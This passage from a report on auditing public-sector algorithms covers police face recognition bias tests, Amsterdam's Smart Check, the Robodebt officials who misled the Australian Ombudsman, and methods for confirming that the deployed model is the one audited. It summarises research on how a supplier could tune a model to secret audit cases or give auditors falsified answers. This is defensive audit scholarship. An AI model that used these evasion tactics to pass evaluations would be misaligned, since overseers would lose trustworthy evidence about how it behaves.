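| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 falsely matched people were Black, although Black people made 29% of the walks. At 0.60, the software's default, Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance and recommended that police use this threshold or a higher one. That advice is sensible because false matches were rare at 0.60. With a watchlist of 10,000, the laboratory expected about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by at that threshold, or around six on the busiest day.

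But a test with only six falsely matched people cannot show that the software treats the groups equally. All six were Asian or Black, while White people made 45% of the walks. If everyone had been equally likely to be falsely matched, there would have been about a 3% chance that none of the six was White. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the 3% implies, but it gives no reason to assume that the gap disappears at 0.60.

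The test also shows how the effects of test conditions can be confused with differences between groups. The volunteers under 18 were police cadets who all came on the most crowded day. The software recognised people aged 20 or under less often than older people (84% against 90%), but on that day it also recognised shorter people much less often than taller ones (77% against 91%), probably because others in the crowd hid them from the camera. Spreading each age group across all five days would have separated the effect of age from that of the crowd. All five days were also sunny, so the test did not measure how well the software works in rain or darkness.

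For searches with still photographs, the software put the right person first every time. The police's summary, the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, reports "no demographic performance variation" for these searches. That is correct for people whose photograph is in the database. But among the strongest wrong matches, those scoring 0.56 or higher, the laboratory found that 11 of the 17 people were Black.

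### The national police database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) later tested different software, made by Cognitec, which UK police use to search the Police National Database for suspects. The test focused on wrong matches and used photographs of 401 of the same volunteers. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not. Any match above the threshold in the second set was a false positive.

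| Threshold | Correct match found | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so a test that did not combine ethnicity and sex would not have shown which group was most affected. No threshold removed every difference. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found the correct match for 98% of Asian people and only 87% of Black people.

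Newspapers reported that the false positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for White women. This ratio comes from the 0.80 threshold, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. It is imprecise because the rate for White women is based on about one false match in roughly 800 searches. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio falls below five, but the gap between the two rates grows from about 10 percentage points to 57.

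Several photographs of one person also carry less information than the same number of photographs of different people. The 60 Black women accounted for roughly 590 searches at each threshold. If those searches had been independent, the standard error of the 9.9% figure would have been about 1.2 points. The laboratory reports 2.6 points, about what 130 independent searches would give, so the true rate could be from about 5% to 15%. Minimum sample sizes should therefore be set by the number of people rather than the number of images.

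A false match in these searches harms the person wrongly picked from the database, who may become a suspect. Which people are wrongly picked depends partly on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and White men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the people police arrest, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%. An auditor therefore needs to test equal groups to measure the error rates, then use the actual mix of searches to work out who is harmed.

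### What the laboratory could not reproduce

The real database holds about 19 million images, over 100 times as many as the test database. If the false positive rate rises in proportion to database size, a rate of 0.2% in the laboratory could become roughly 20% in practice. This is a rough estimate, because proportional scaling is reliable only for small rates and the real database contains a different mix of people.

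Real photographs are also worse than those of the volunteers, whose faces were in focus, with their eyes open and visible. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland made about 4,000 searches in 2023–24, and Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches* reports that about 2% of them produced a match. Some of the people sought were probably not in the database, so image quality may not explain the whole difference.

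Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the software is more likely to list people from some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". The police have not disclosed the threshold in force, but the *Summary* says that at this setting the software finds the correct match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that happened only at thresholds of roughly 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black people was at least 5.5%.

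The Home Office relies on trained operators and investigating officers to reject wrong matches. Researchers explained in evidence to the UK Parliament that human judgement matters because the software only lists candidates and a person decides who is in the picture. But neither laboratory test included operators. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that some made too few further enquiries before acting. An auditor could test this safeguard by giving operators lists of candidates, some without the right person, and recording how often they pick someone anyway and which group that person belongs to.

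The Home Office has bought replacement software, which the laboratory tested on the same volunteers. In 2026 the laboratory used them again to test another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, as the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* explains. Reusing the photographs makes the systems comparable, but anything unusual about these 400 people affects every result, and a supplier who obtained the photographs could tune its software to them.

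### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a fair model, Smart Check, but got unexpected results when it used the model on new cases. Smart Check scored welfare applications on 15 items, such as income, assets and earlier benefits, and flagged some for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests. The city had trained the model on past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

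The original model gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures and better on one. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot give both groups the same false positive rate, rate of missed cases and share of flags that are wrong. The difference may come from biased labels, and no choice of measure would reveal that. Amsterdam chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

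The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data, and the gap by nationality nearly vanished. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, which the city had not intended.

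In 2023, the city piloted the adjusted model on all incoming applications for about three months. (Lighthouse Reports gives the dates as June to August, while the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* gives April to July.) The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but these were hardly more likely to find a problem. The city shelved the model that November.

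Lighthouse Reports found the reversal hard to explain. The threshold was probably too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data, which would explain why the model flagged too many people but not why the bias changed direction. Applicants may have changed since 2021–22, or the reversal may be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, an auditor would need about 1,600 of each to distinguish that difference from chance, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the pilot. The pilot therefore shows that a good result on old cases may not hold for new ones, but it does not show that the adjustment caused the new bias.

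The model replaced the caseworkers' first check for every application, so nobody could compare the two on the same population. The city could have made that comparison by sending a random half of the applications to the model and the rest to caseworkers. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes the city's earlier statement that the model treats most groups more equally than staff do.

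### What a standard should demand

The auditor should fix the sampling plan before seeing any results. The plan should state the groups, the measure, the threshold, the margin of error and the period from which the cases come. The agency may point out practical problems, but the auditor should draw the cases from the complete log of decisions. The agency should also record which cases it used for training and which for testing. Amsterdam could not reproduce that split when it reran its analysis for Lighthouse Reports.

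The standard should require enough people from each group to reach a stated margin of error. If a group is too small for this, the auditor can combine several years of cases or examine every case, and should report the remaining uncertainty instead of leaving the group out.

A standard should also stop treating "no statistically significant difference" as a pass, since a system is more likely to pass that test when the sample is small. Suppose the law allows a gap of up to three points, and an auditor measures 1.5 points with a margin of two. The true gap could be anywhere from −0.5 to 3.5 points. The difference is not statistically significant because the range includes zero, but the auditor has not shown that the gap is within the legal limit. The system should pass only if the whole range is within that limit.

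The system should be retested after any new version, retraining, change of threshold or new use. A change in the population is harder to notice, so the agency should continue its random checks throughout the year and track flag rates by group, with limits set in advance that trigger a new test. In the UK, a planned oversight body for police biometrics could impose such rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises it powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Until then, much depends on individual forces. Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the ICO, the data protection regulator. The national database search, however, stayed in use after police chiefs learned of its bias.

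## How audited bodies have misled their overseers

Even a well-designed sample is only as reliable as the log of decisions it comes from, which the agency keeps. The agency also holds the contracts, test results and legal advice, so auditors depend on its staff to find and hand over the relevant documents. In Australia, officials responsible for a debt-collection algorithm known as Robodebt withheld a crucial document from an overseer. Two inquiries have since reconstructed what happened.

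### What Robodebt calculated

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. From 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these reports with the annual income that employers had declared to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the department's system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, and recalculated the benefit from these averages. The department then demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment.

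A person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and live on benefits for the other half. Their employer would declare A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The system would then calculate A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, even though every report was correct.

The department had previously used such differences to pick about 20,000 files a year for manual review. From September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the overview of the official inquiry's report, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by late January 2017, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

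### The Ombudsman's questions and the department's answers

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. Its lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and a ministerial brief in February 2015 said the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet a month later did not mention averaging and claimed that the government would keep assessing income as before.

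In January 2017, after weeks of news reports about wrong debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation. Emails in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) show that within days, an official at Social Services responded by asking one of the department's lawyers whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". She answered yes, but only in general terms, citing no statute or court case. She later recalled hearing that the department needed a legal justification.

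On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging that Social Services had received, past or present. Staff planned to send only the new advice. The lawyer then found the 2014 advice and told them the request covered it too. Her manager agreed, and by 11 am on 23 February a colleague had drafted a reply enclosing both. At 4.21 pm, the department sent a reply with only the new, favourable advice.

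The Ombudsman's office noticed the gap because it had also obtained documents from Human Services, including the 2015 ministerial brief, which mentioned that Social Services had advised a change in the law. The office asked for that advice the next day. Social Services then sent the 2014 advice and claimed in a note that no new law was necessary because Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct their income details. The Royal Commission found this untrue because the proposal had always included that opportunity.

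Human Services tried to shape the findings. When the Ombudsman's office shared an outline of its report, one official told colleagues that this was a "great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He suggested that the office, which was short of time, could paste in the department's wording.

### How the report protected the scheme

In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised many technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report to journalists, opposition politicians, welfare groups, academics and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was legal. The Royal Commission, quoted by The Canberra Times, said the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

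Deception was only part of the cause. The Ombudsman's staff understood how averaging worked, and an appendix to their draft concluded that no statute authorised it. Someone removed the appendix before publication, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no explanation. The acting Ombudsman also decided not to seek outside legal advice. By then the office had the 2014 advice, so it could have published the right answer despite the misleading note.

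The Ombudsman raised the question of legality again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to leave it out of a follow-up report in 2019. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, after its most senior legal adviser concluded that averages could not prove a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

### Findings against officials and new powers

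The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided to take no action. It had to reconsider after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026, the Anti-Corruption Commission found that two retired officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 about the use of averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, in 2017. She denied intending to mislead. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015.

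The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors. It judged the admissible evidence too weak to convict them, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions that witnesses had made to the commission.

The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* notes that the Ombudsman could have compelled the departments to produce documents but relied on requests, which carried no penalty for an incomplete answer. In February 2025, Australia adopted the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* to strengthen the office. As the committee describes the bill, it requires agency heads and their staff to assist the Ombudsman, allows the Ombudsman's officers to search an agency's electronic records remotely, and makes it an offence not to give those officers reasonable help.

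The government expected agencies to block access to records that were not relevant to an investigation. The Ombudsman objected that his office needed to decide what was relevant. The Robodebt case supports his objection, since Social Services staff had first argued that the 2014 advice should be left out because the request did not cover it.

### Six targets of manipulation

Audit manipulation can distort six parts of an audit.

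| Target | What the auditee does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Keeps a system, question or period out of the audit | An agency leaves a model off its list of algorithms |
| Records | Withholds, alters or backdates documents | Social Services left the 2014 advice out of its first reply |
| Sample | Supplies cases that are easier than usual | The benefits agency offers claims only from its best-run office |
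| Version | Presents a system that differs from the deployed version | Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test |
| Timing | Behaves better only during the audit, or holds back evidence until it is over | An agency suspends its most doubtful investigations for the month of the audit |
| Auditor's judgement | Gives false explanations or presses for milder wording | Social Services claimed that the process had changed since 2014 |

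Technical checks can reveal a substituted version or a selective sample, but they would not have exposed what Social Services did. Averaging was part of Robodebt's design, so comparing the software with its specification could not have revealed a fault. The deception was about whether the design was lawful, and the evidence was in emails and legal files.

### Deception, error and disorder

The misleading note to the Ombudsman began as an honest draft, which said it was unclear, after so much time, whether Social Services had misunderstood the original proposal or Human Services had later changed it. Catherine Halbert, a senior official who had taken over the subject only weeks before the investigation, replied that Human Services had adjusted the process and that Social Services had also come to understand it better. A colleague then rewrote the note to state her explanation as fact.

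The Royal Commission concluded that Halbert knew the note was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that she had no first-hand knowledge and had probably relied on what colleagues' emails seemed to show. But it found that Wilson, who approved the note, knew it was misleading.

Disorder also contributed. Responsibility had moved between teams, the new team could not find all the records, and a manager whom Halbert telephoned on his holiday said he could not remember. Such disorder is probably far more common than deceit. Justice Murphy of Australia's Federal Court, considering Robodebt in 2021, recalled the saying that "one should usually choose a stuff up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

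Evidence that an agency seriously wronged the public is not enough to prove that it deceived its regulator. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had unlawfully used nationality in a model that selected childcare benefit applications for checks. The tax administration had also kept dual nationality records for about 1.4 million people when it should have deleted them. Those findings concern how the agency used people's data, and to establish deception an investigator would also need to show what officials knew when they answered the authority's questions and what they left out.

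Auditors should respond differently to each problem. They can ask the agency to correct an error, then check whether the error affected other evidence. If records are missing, they should look for another source and report the gap. In cases of wishful reporting, where staff state a hopeful guess as fact, auditors should ask who knows it first-hand. None of the people who drafted the note to the Ombudsman did. If auditors find signs of deception, they should stop relying on anything the same people supplied until they can confirm it elsewhere, and refer the matter to a body that can investigate.

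Auditors do not have to prove intent. Even with the power to compel witnesses to answer, the National Anti-Corruption Commission needed 35 days of hearings and evidence from 39 people to reach its view. An auditor can report that a department failed to supply a requested document and leave others to determine the motive.

### Professional scepticism

INTOSAI's public audit standard, ISSAI 100, already requires professional scepticism. Auditors must keep a professional distance and question the evidence while staying open to other views, without assuming that officials are either lying or telling the truth. They must also assess the fraud risks that matter for the audit and stay alert to fraud throughout.

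A sceptical Ombudsman's office would have examined the 2017 advice closely and asked to see the question that prompted it. The instructions for the 2014 advice would have been even more useful, because they described a proposal substantively the same as the scheme in operation, but Social Services did not send them. The Royal Commission considered this omission deliberate, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it more likely that Wilson had not considered whether the instructions were relevant.

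ISA 240, the international standard on fraud in financial audits, requires auditors to investigate further if they have reason to think that a document is not authentic. They must also assume that every organisation has a risk of managers overriding controls, and test for it even when they suspect nobody. A revised version of the standard applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

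But ISA 240 covers financial statements, while most algorithm audits are performance or compliance audits. Its definition of fraud is also too narrow, because it requires deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. An official who hides a legal opinion to spare a minister embarrassment may gain no advantage that an auditor would recognise. A standard for public algorithms should therefore cover any attempt to mislead the auditor, whatever the motive.

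The guides written for AI concentrate on risks other than deception by the audited body. An auditor could follow GAO's framework or the five-country white paper and still accept a false answer about the training data. Supreme audit institutions that follow the ISSAIs must be sceptical anyway, but a data scientist or consultancy hired for the technical work may never have read those standards. AI audit guides should therefore repeat the duty to be sceptical and explain how to apply it to code, data and test results.

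### Does suspicion destroy cooperation?

Auditors learn a great deal from staff who talk freely. If auditors treat everyone as a suspect, staff may answer only the exact question asked and put less in writing. That would be a serious loss, because the Robodebt inquiries depended on candid emails.

Auditors can check evidence without accusing anyone if they run the same checks in every audit. They could search part of the agency's records themselves, ask a second body for its copies of important documents, and interview some staff without their managers. An agency that knows every other agency faces the same checks has no reason to take offence. Asking a second body for its copies exposed the missing advice in 2017, and it required no suspicion of Social Services.

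Some evidence suggests that overseers can compel access and still have good relations with the agencies they oversee. The heads of Australia's intelligence agencies must by law give their inspector-general all reasonable facilities and assistance, and he told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that he received a very high level of cooperation. This is, however, one overseer's account of his own work.

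The Ombudsman told the same committee that he did not expect to use remote access routinely. But if the office searches records only when it distrusts an agency, every search implies an accusation, and officials may hesitate to order one. Using remote access in a small random share of investigations would avoid this and would also catch problems nobody suspected. Routine checks take time, so auditors should concentrate them on the documents and data that support their main conclusions.

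### Penalties, whistleblowers and signatures

When Australia's Department of Social Services misled the Ombudsman, the law already set penalties of up to 12 months in prison for knowingly giving the government false or misleading information, and up to five years for dishonestly influencing a public official. These penalties did not deter the department, probably because officials rarely face such charges and intent is hard to prove.

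Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, a company that gives authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. A fine may deter a supplier, but taxpayers would pay a benefits agency's fine. Personal consequences, such as disciplinary action, are more likely to influence officials and do not require proof to the criminal standard. They also need to apply to officials who have left, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended allowing disciplinary declarations against former public servants.

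Penalties deter only if someone discovers the deception, and insiders are often the first to know. Five days after the incomplete reply, the lawyer who had found the 2014 advice wrote to a colleague that she understood a decision "at Deputy Secretary level" had kept the advice from the Ombudsman. People in her position need a way to tell the auditor without going through the managers involved, and protection from dismissal or demotion if they do. The same protection should cover the supplier's staff, whatever their confidentiality agreements say. Auditors should treat a tip as a lead to check, because an informant can be mistaken or bear a grudge.

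Requiring a named official to sign the agency's answers can also help, but a general assurance is worth little. The head of Social Services wrote to the Ombudsman that the system operated in line with the law, but heads of large departments usually have to rely on their staff for such statements. The person who directed the search for documents should instead sign a statement of where staff looked, what they found, what they left out and why. The Royal Commission also recommended that an agency's legal division oversee its responses to the Ombudsman's own investigations.

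Such a statement would have settled who was responsible for removing the 2014 advice from the draft reply, one of the hardest questions in the Robodebt case. Eight years later, none of the officials who might have removed it could remember doing so. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had to infer the answer from the timing of emails and from Wilson's concession that she had probably made or ordered the change.

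## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

Even if the agency's answers are truthful, the sample is sound and the benefits model passes every test, the result applies only to the version the auditor tested. If the agency's server runs a version with a lower threshold, or with parameters from a later retraining, claimants get decisions from a system that nobody has audited. This can happen without intent to deceive, for instance when a supplier installs an update overnight or a regional office keeps last year's software. Auditors can check for accidents and cheating in the same way, by comparing the audited version with the deployed one.

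### Re-running past decisions

The simplest check is to rerun past decisions. The auditor needs a copy of the audited version of the model and the agency's log, which should show what data the model received for each claim and what score it gave. The auditor picks decisions at random, runs their data through the audited version and compares the new scores with the recorded ones. With a conventional scoring model, even one mismatch needs an explanation.

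If a share f of all decisions differs from what the audited version gives, the probability that k random checks catch at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Each check misses with probability 1 − f, and the difference goes unnoticed only if all k checks miss.

| Share of decisions that differ | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

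The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes, but it does depend on which decisions the auditor samples. Suppose a different version of the system changes 1,000 of 100,000 decisions, and all 1,000 concern a group that submitted 5,000 claims. If the auditor samples from the whole caseload, f is 1% and 299 checks are needed, but sampling only from that group raises f to 20% and reduces the number to 14. The auditor should therefore use a stratified sample here too.

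Replays should also continue after the audit, because the agency can change the model the next day. At 25 replays a month, an auditor would need a year to reach 299, so a change that affects 1% of decisions could go unnoticed for that long. Within three months, the auditor would probably detect a change that affects 5% of decisions.

The auditor should compare both scores and flags, because retraining may shift nearly every score slightly while changing few flags, and a new threshold changes flags without changing scores. Some programs also make random choices using a starting number, called the seed, which is often based on the time of day. The auditor can repeat such a decision exactly only if the log includes the seed. The auditor also needs the same versions of any supporting software, because an update to a shared component can change the results even when the system's own code is unchanged.

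A replay cannot show that the log is genuine, because an agency could have rewritten its log to fit the audited version. The auditor should therefore compare some entries with records the agency does not control, such as letters that claimants received or the supplier's invoices for scored claims.

### What the log has to contain

The EU AI Act requires logs, but not necessarily ones that allow a replay. Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

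For other high-risk systems, such as the benefits model, the Act specifies only the purposes of the log, which include identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates. A supplier could argue that a record of errors and restarts is enough, but an auditor could not use it to replay any decision. The retention period is also short, so an auditor who comes every two years might find logs for only the last six months.

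A standard for public algorithms should require the agency to log, for every decision, the data as the model received them, the score, the threshold, the time, the version and any random seed. The agency should keep these entries at least until the next audit is complete. Keeping claimants' data for years creates a privacy risk, which the agency can reduce by keeping full entries only for a random sample after the first few months. The auditor should choose that sample after the decisions are made, because an agency that knew in advance which cases it had to keep could treat them more carefully.

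### Tests in normal use

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. Their software detected the fixed routine of a laboratory emissions test and turned on full emissions controls only during the test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to several diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that had met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory emitted 5 to 35 times that limit on the road. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

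The EU then changed when and where it tests cars. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. Because traffic and weather affect the results, the rules at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

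An audit on the agency's test server resembles the laboratory test. For the equivalent of a road test, the auditor general could submit invented claims through the public website and check whether the scores match those of the audited version. The law would have to permit such claims, and an official outside the fraud unit would need a sealed list of them to stop any payment. Invented people may also fail identity checks, so few tests will be possible. These tests can confirm that the public website uses the audited version, while replays cover many more decisions.

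Surprise also helps when auditors visit in person, as the engineering colleges did for their repeat measurements in Gujarat. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that regulators usually have to notify online platforms before an audit. They note that a study of Facebook's recommendations was criticised after discrepancies emerged between the algorithm's behaviour before and during the study. Such a discrepancy means the results may not describe the ordinary service, though it does not prove intent. A public auditor can announce that an audit will take place during the year without revealing the dates or the cases.

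Keeping the audit cases secret matters even if the agency never swaps the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) examines what a dishonest supplier could do if it knew the audit cases before finishing its model. In one experiment, the model was over 99% accurate on the audit cases but less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. Checking the version would not have helped, because the audited model was the deployed one. Six of the nine published certification schemes the paper reviews were at least partly vulnerable.

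Their remedy is for the supplier to finalise its model before it is tested on cases that were not used to build it. Once a supplier has learned much about a set of cases, the auditor should not use them again. Replacing cases is expensive when test data are hard to collect, as with the volunteers' photographs that Britain's National Physical Laboratory has used to test several face recognition systems.

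### How much an auditor can establish from queries

Some researchers have tried to choose queries so well that the answers limit what the company can do afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model the company could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers:

|μ(h) − m| ≤ ε for every such model h

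Here m is the auditor's estimate of the gap between two groups, μ(h) is the gap that model h would produce, and ε is the error the auditor will accept. Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows the company's model type and the make-up of the population. They also assume that any new model still gives the same answers to the auditor's queries.

A random sample does not meet this definition, because a flexible model could keep its answers for the people sampled and change all the others. If the auditor asks about 1,000 of a group's 2,000 members, the group's rate could still move by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang's method picks each query to narrow down the possible models, and stops when the gaps that the remaining models would produce differ by no more than 2ε. In the worst case, no method that avoids random choices needs fewer queries. But finding the best query takes too much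 computing power in practice, so Yan and Zhang also designed a faster, randomised method that needs a comparable number.

The approach suits simple systems. If the auditor knows that a formula adds up points for five characteristics, a few well-chosen queries can reveal how many points each one carries. The approach doesn't have this advantage with more flexible models. Godinot (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a model can fit any data, no choice of queries beats random sampling.

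Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far such a model could depart from the audited one. If the auditor checks B cases, the company can still widen the gap by at least

(N − B) / s

where s is the size of the larger group and N is the number of results the company would have to change to make the gap as wide as possible. Suppose the benefits model flags 2% of claims from each of two nationalities, and each nationality submits 10,000 claims. For the widest gap, the agency would flag the 9,800 unflagged claims of one nationality and clear the 200 flagged claims of the other, so N is 10,000. After 1,000 checks, it could still create a gap of 90 percentage points, and after 9,000 checks a gap of 10 points.

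This is a worst case, and people would soon notice if an agency flagged nine in ten claims from one nationality. *Fairness Auditing* tested ordinary types of model and found smaller departures, which shrank as the auditor checked more cases but did not disappear. An auditor therefore cannot rely on queries alone to establish how a flexible model behaves, and also needs evidence about the version in use.

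### Checking answers against known results

A company might also give the auditor different answers from those it gives everyone else. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a defence for auditors who already know some of the right answers. For the benefits model, these could come from randomly selected claims that investigators had checked. The auditor queries the model on these claims and checks whether the gap between groups is acceptable and whether the model makes no more errors than a good model would. An agency that altered the answers to make the model look fair would get more of them wrong and might exceed the error limit.

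The claims and their results must stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company that knows how the auditor will judge its answers can always find answers that look both fair and honest. They assume an honest company never exceeds the error limit. They also assume the company recognises every audit query and sees them all before answering, which makes the auditor's task as hard as possible.

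They tested the method on photographs of celebrities and on US census data about employment. In many cases, the simulated company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the number of audit cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap the company could hide fell to zero in the experiment where the model judged whether a person in a photograph was smiling. In the other three experiments, the company could always hide some of the gap.

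Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. Fraud is much harder to predict, as Rotterdam's model showed, so the limit for a benefits model would have to be looser. The method also fails if the known results show no gap between the groups, because answers altered to look fair would still match those results. An auditor who suspects false answers should ask for the model's internal values, which Goyal and colleagues found decisive for detecting manipulation.

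### Fingerprints recorded in advance

If auditors can obtain a copy of the model, they can use a cryptographic commitment to check that nobody has changed it:

1. The agency puts the code, parameters, settings and threshold into one file. A standard program calculates a fingerprint from the file, typically 64 characters long, whatever the file's size.
2. The agency sends the fingerprint to the auditor or publishes it, which fixes the date.
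3. When the agency later hands over the file, the auditor calculates the fingerprint again. If anyone has changed even one character, the two fingerprints will differ.

Cruder checks, such as comparing file sizes, miss many changes. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of web pages in which 298 fingerprints changed between visits. In 294 of those cases, the page was exactly as long as before.

The fingerprint does not reveal the contents of a large file, so an agency can publish the fingerprint and keep the model confidential. Short secrets need more protection. A threshold with two decimals has only 101 possible values between 0 and 1, and anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each to find the right one. The agency can prevent this by appending a long random number to the file before it calculates the fingerprint. It later gives the auditor both the file and the number.

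Commitments also protect logs. If the agency sends the auditor a fingerprint of the day's log every evening, it can't rewrite last month's decisions to match a replay. But it could still leave out or invent an entry before sending the fingerprint.

A fingerprint shows that a file has not changed, but not that the server uses it. An agency could also record fingerprints for two versions and show the auditor the better one. To guard against both problems, the auditor should require every log entry to include the fingerprint of the version that made the decision, then rerun a sample of decisions on those versions to check that the results match. If the agency cannot produce the file behind a fingerprint, the auditor should report those decisions as unverifiable. The law could go further and presume that the missing file was unfavourable to the agency, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys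 evidence.

Fingerprints and replays require almost no resources and work for a model of any size. They should be the standard check for a public auditor with the right to copy the model.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

Sometimes the auditor has no right to see the model, or the agency wants to convince the public without publishing it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For the benefits model, the agency would record separate commitments to the model, a claimant's data and the score. It would then prove that the committed model gives that score for those data.

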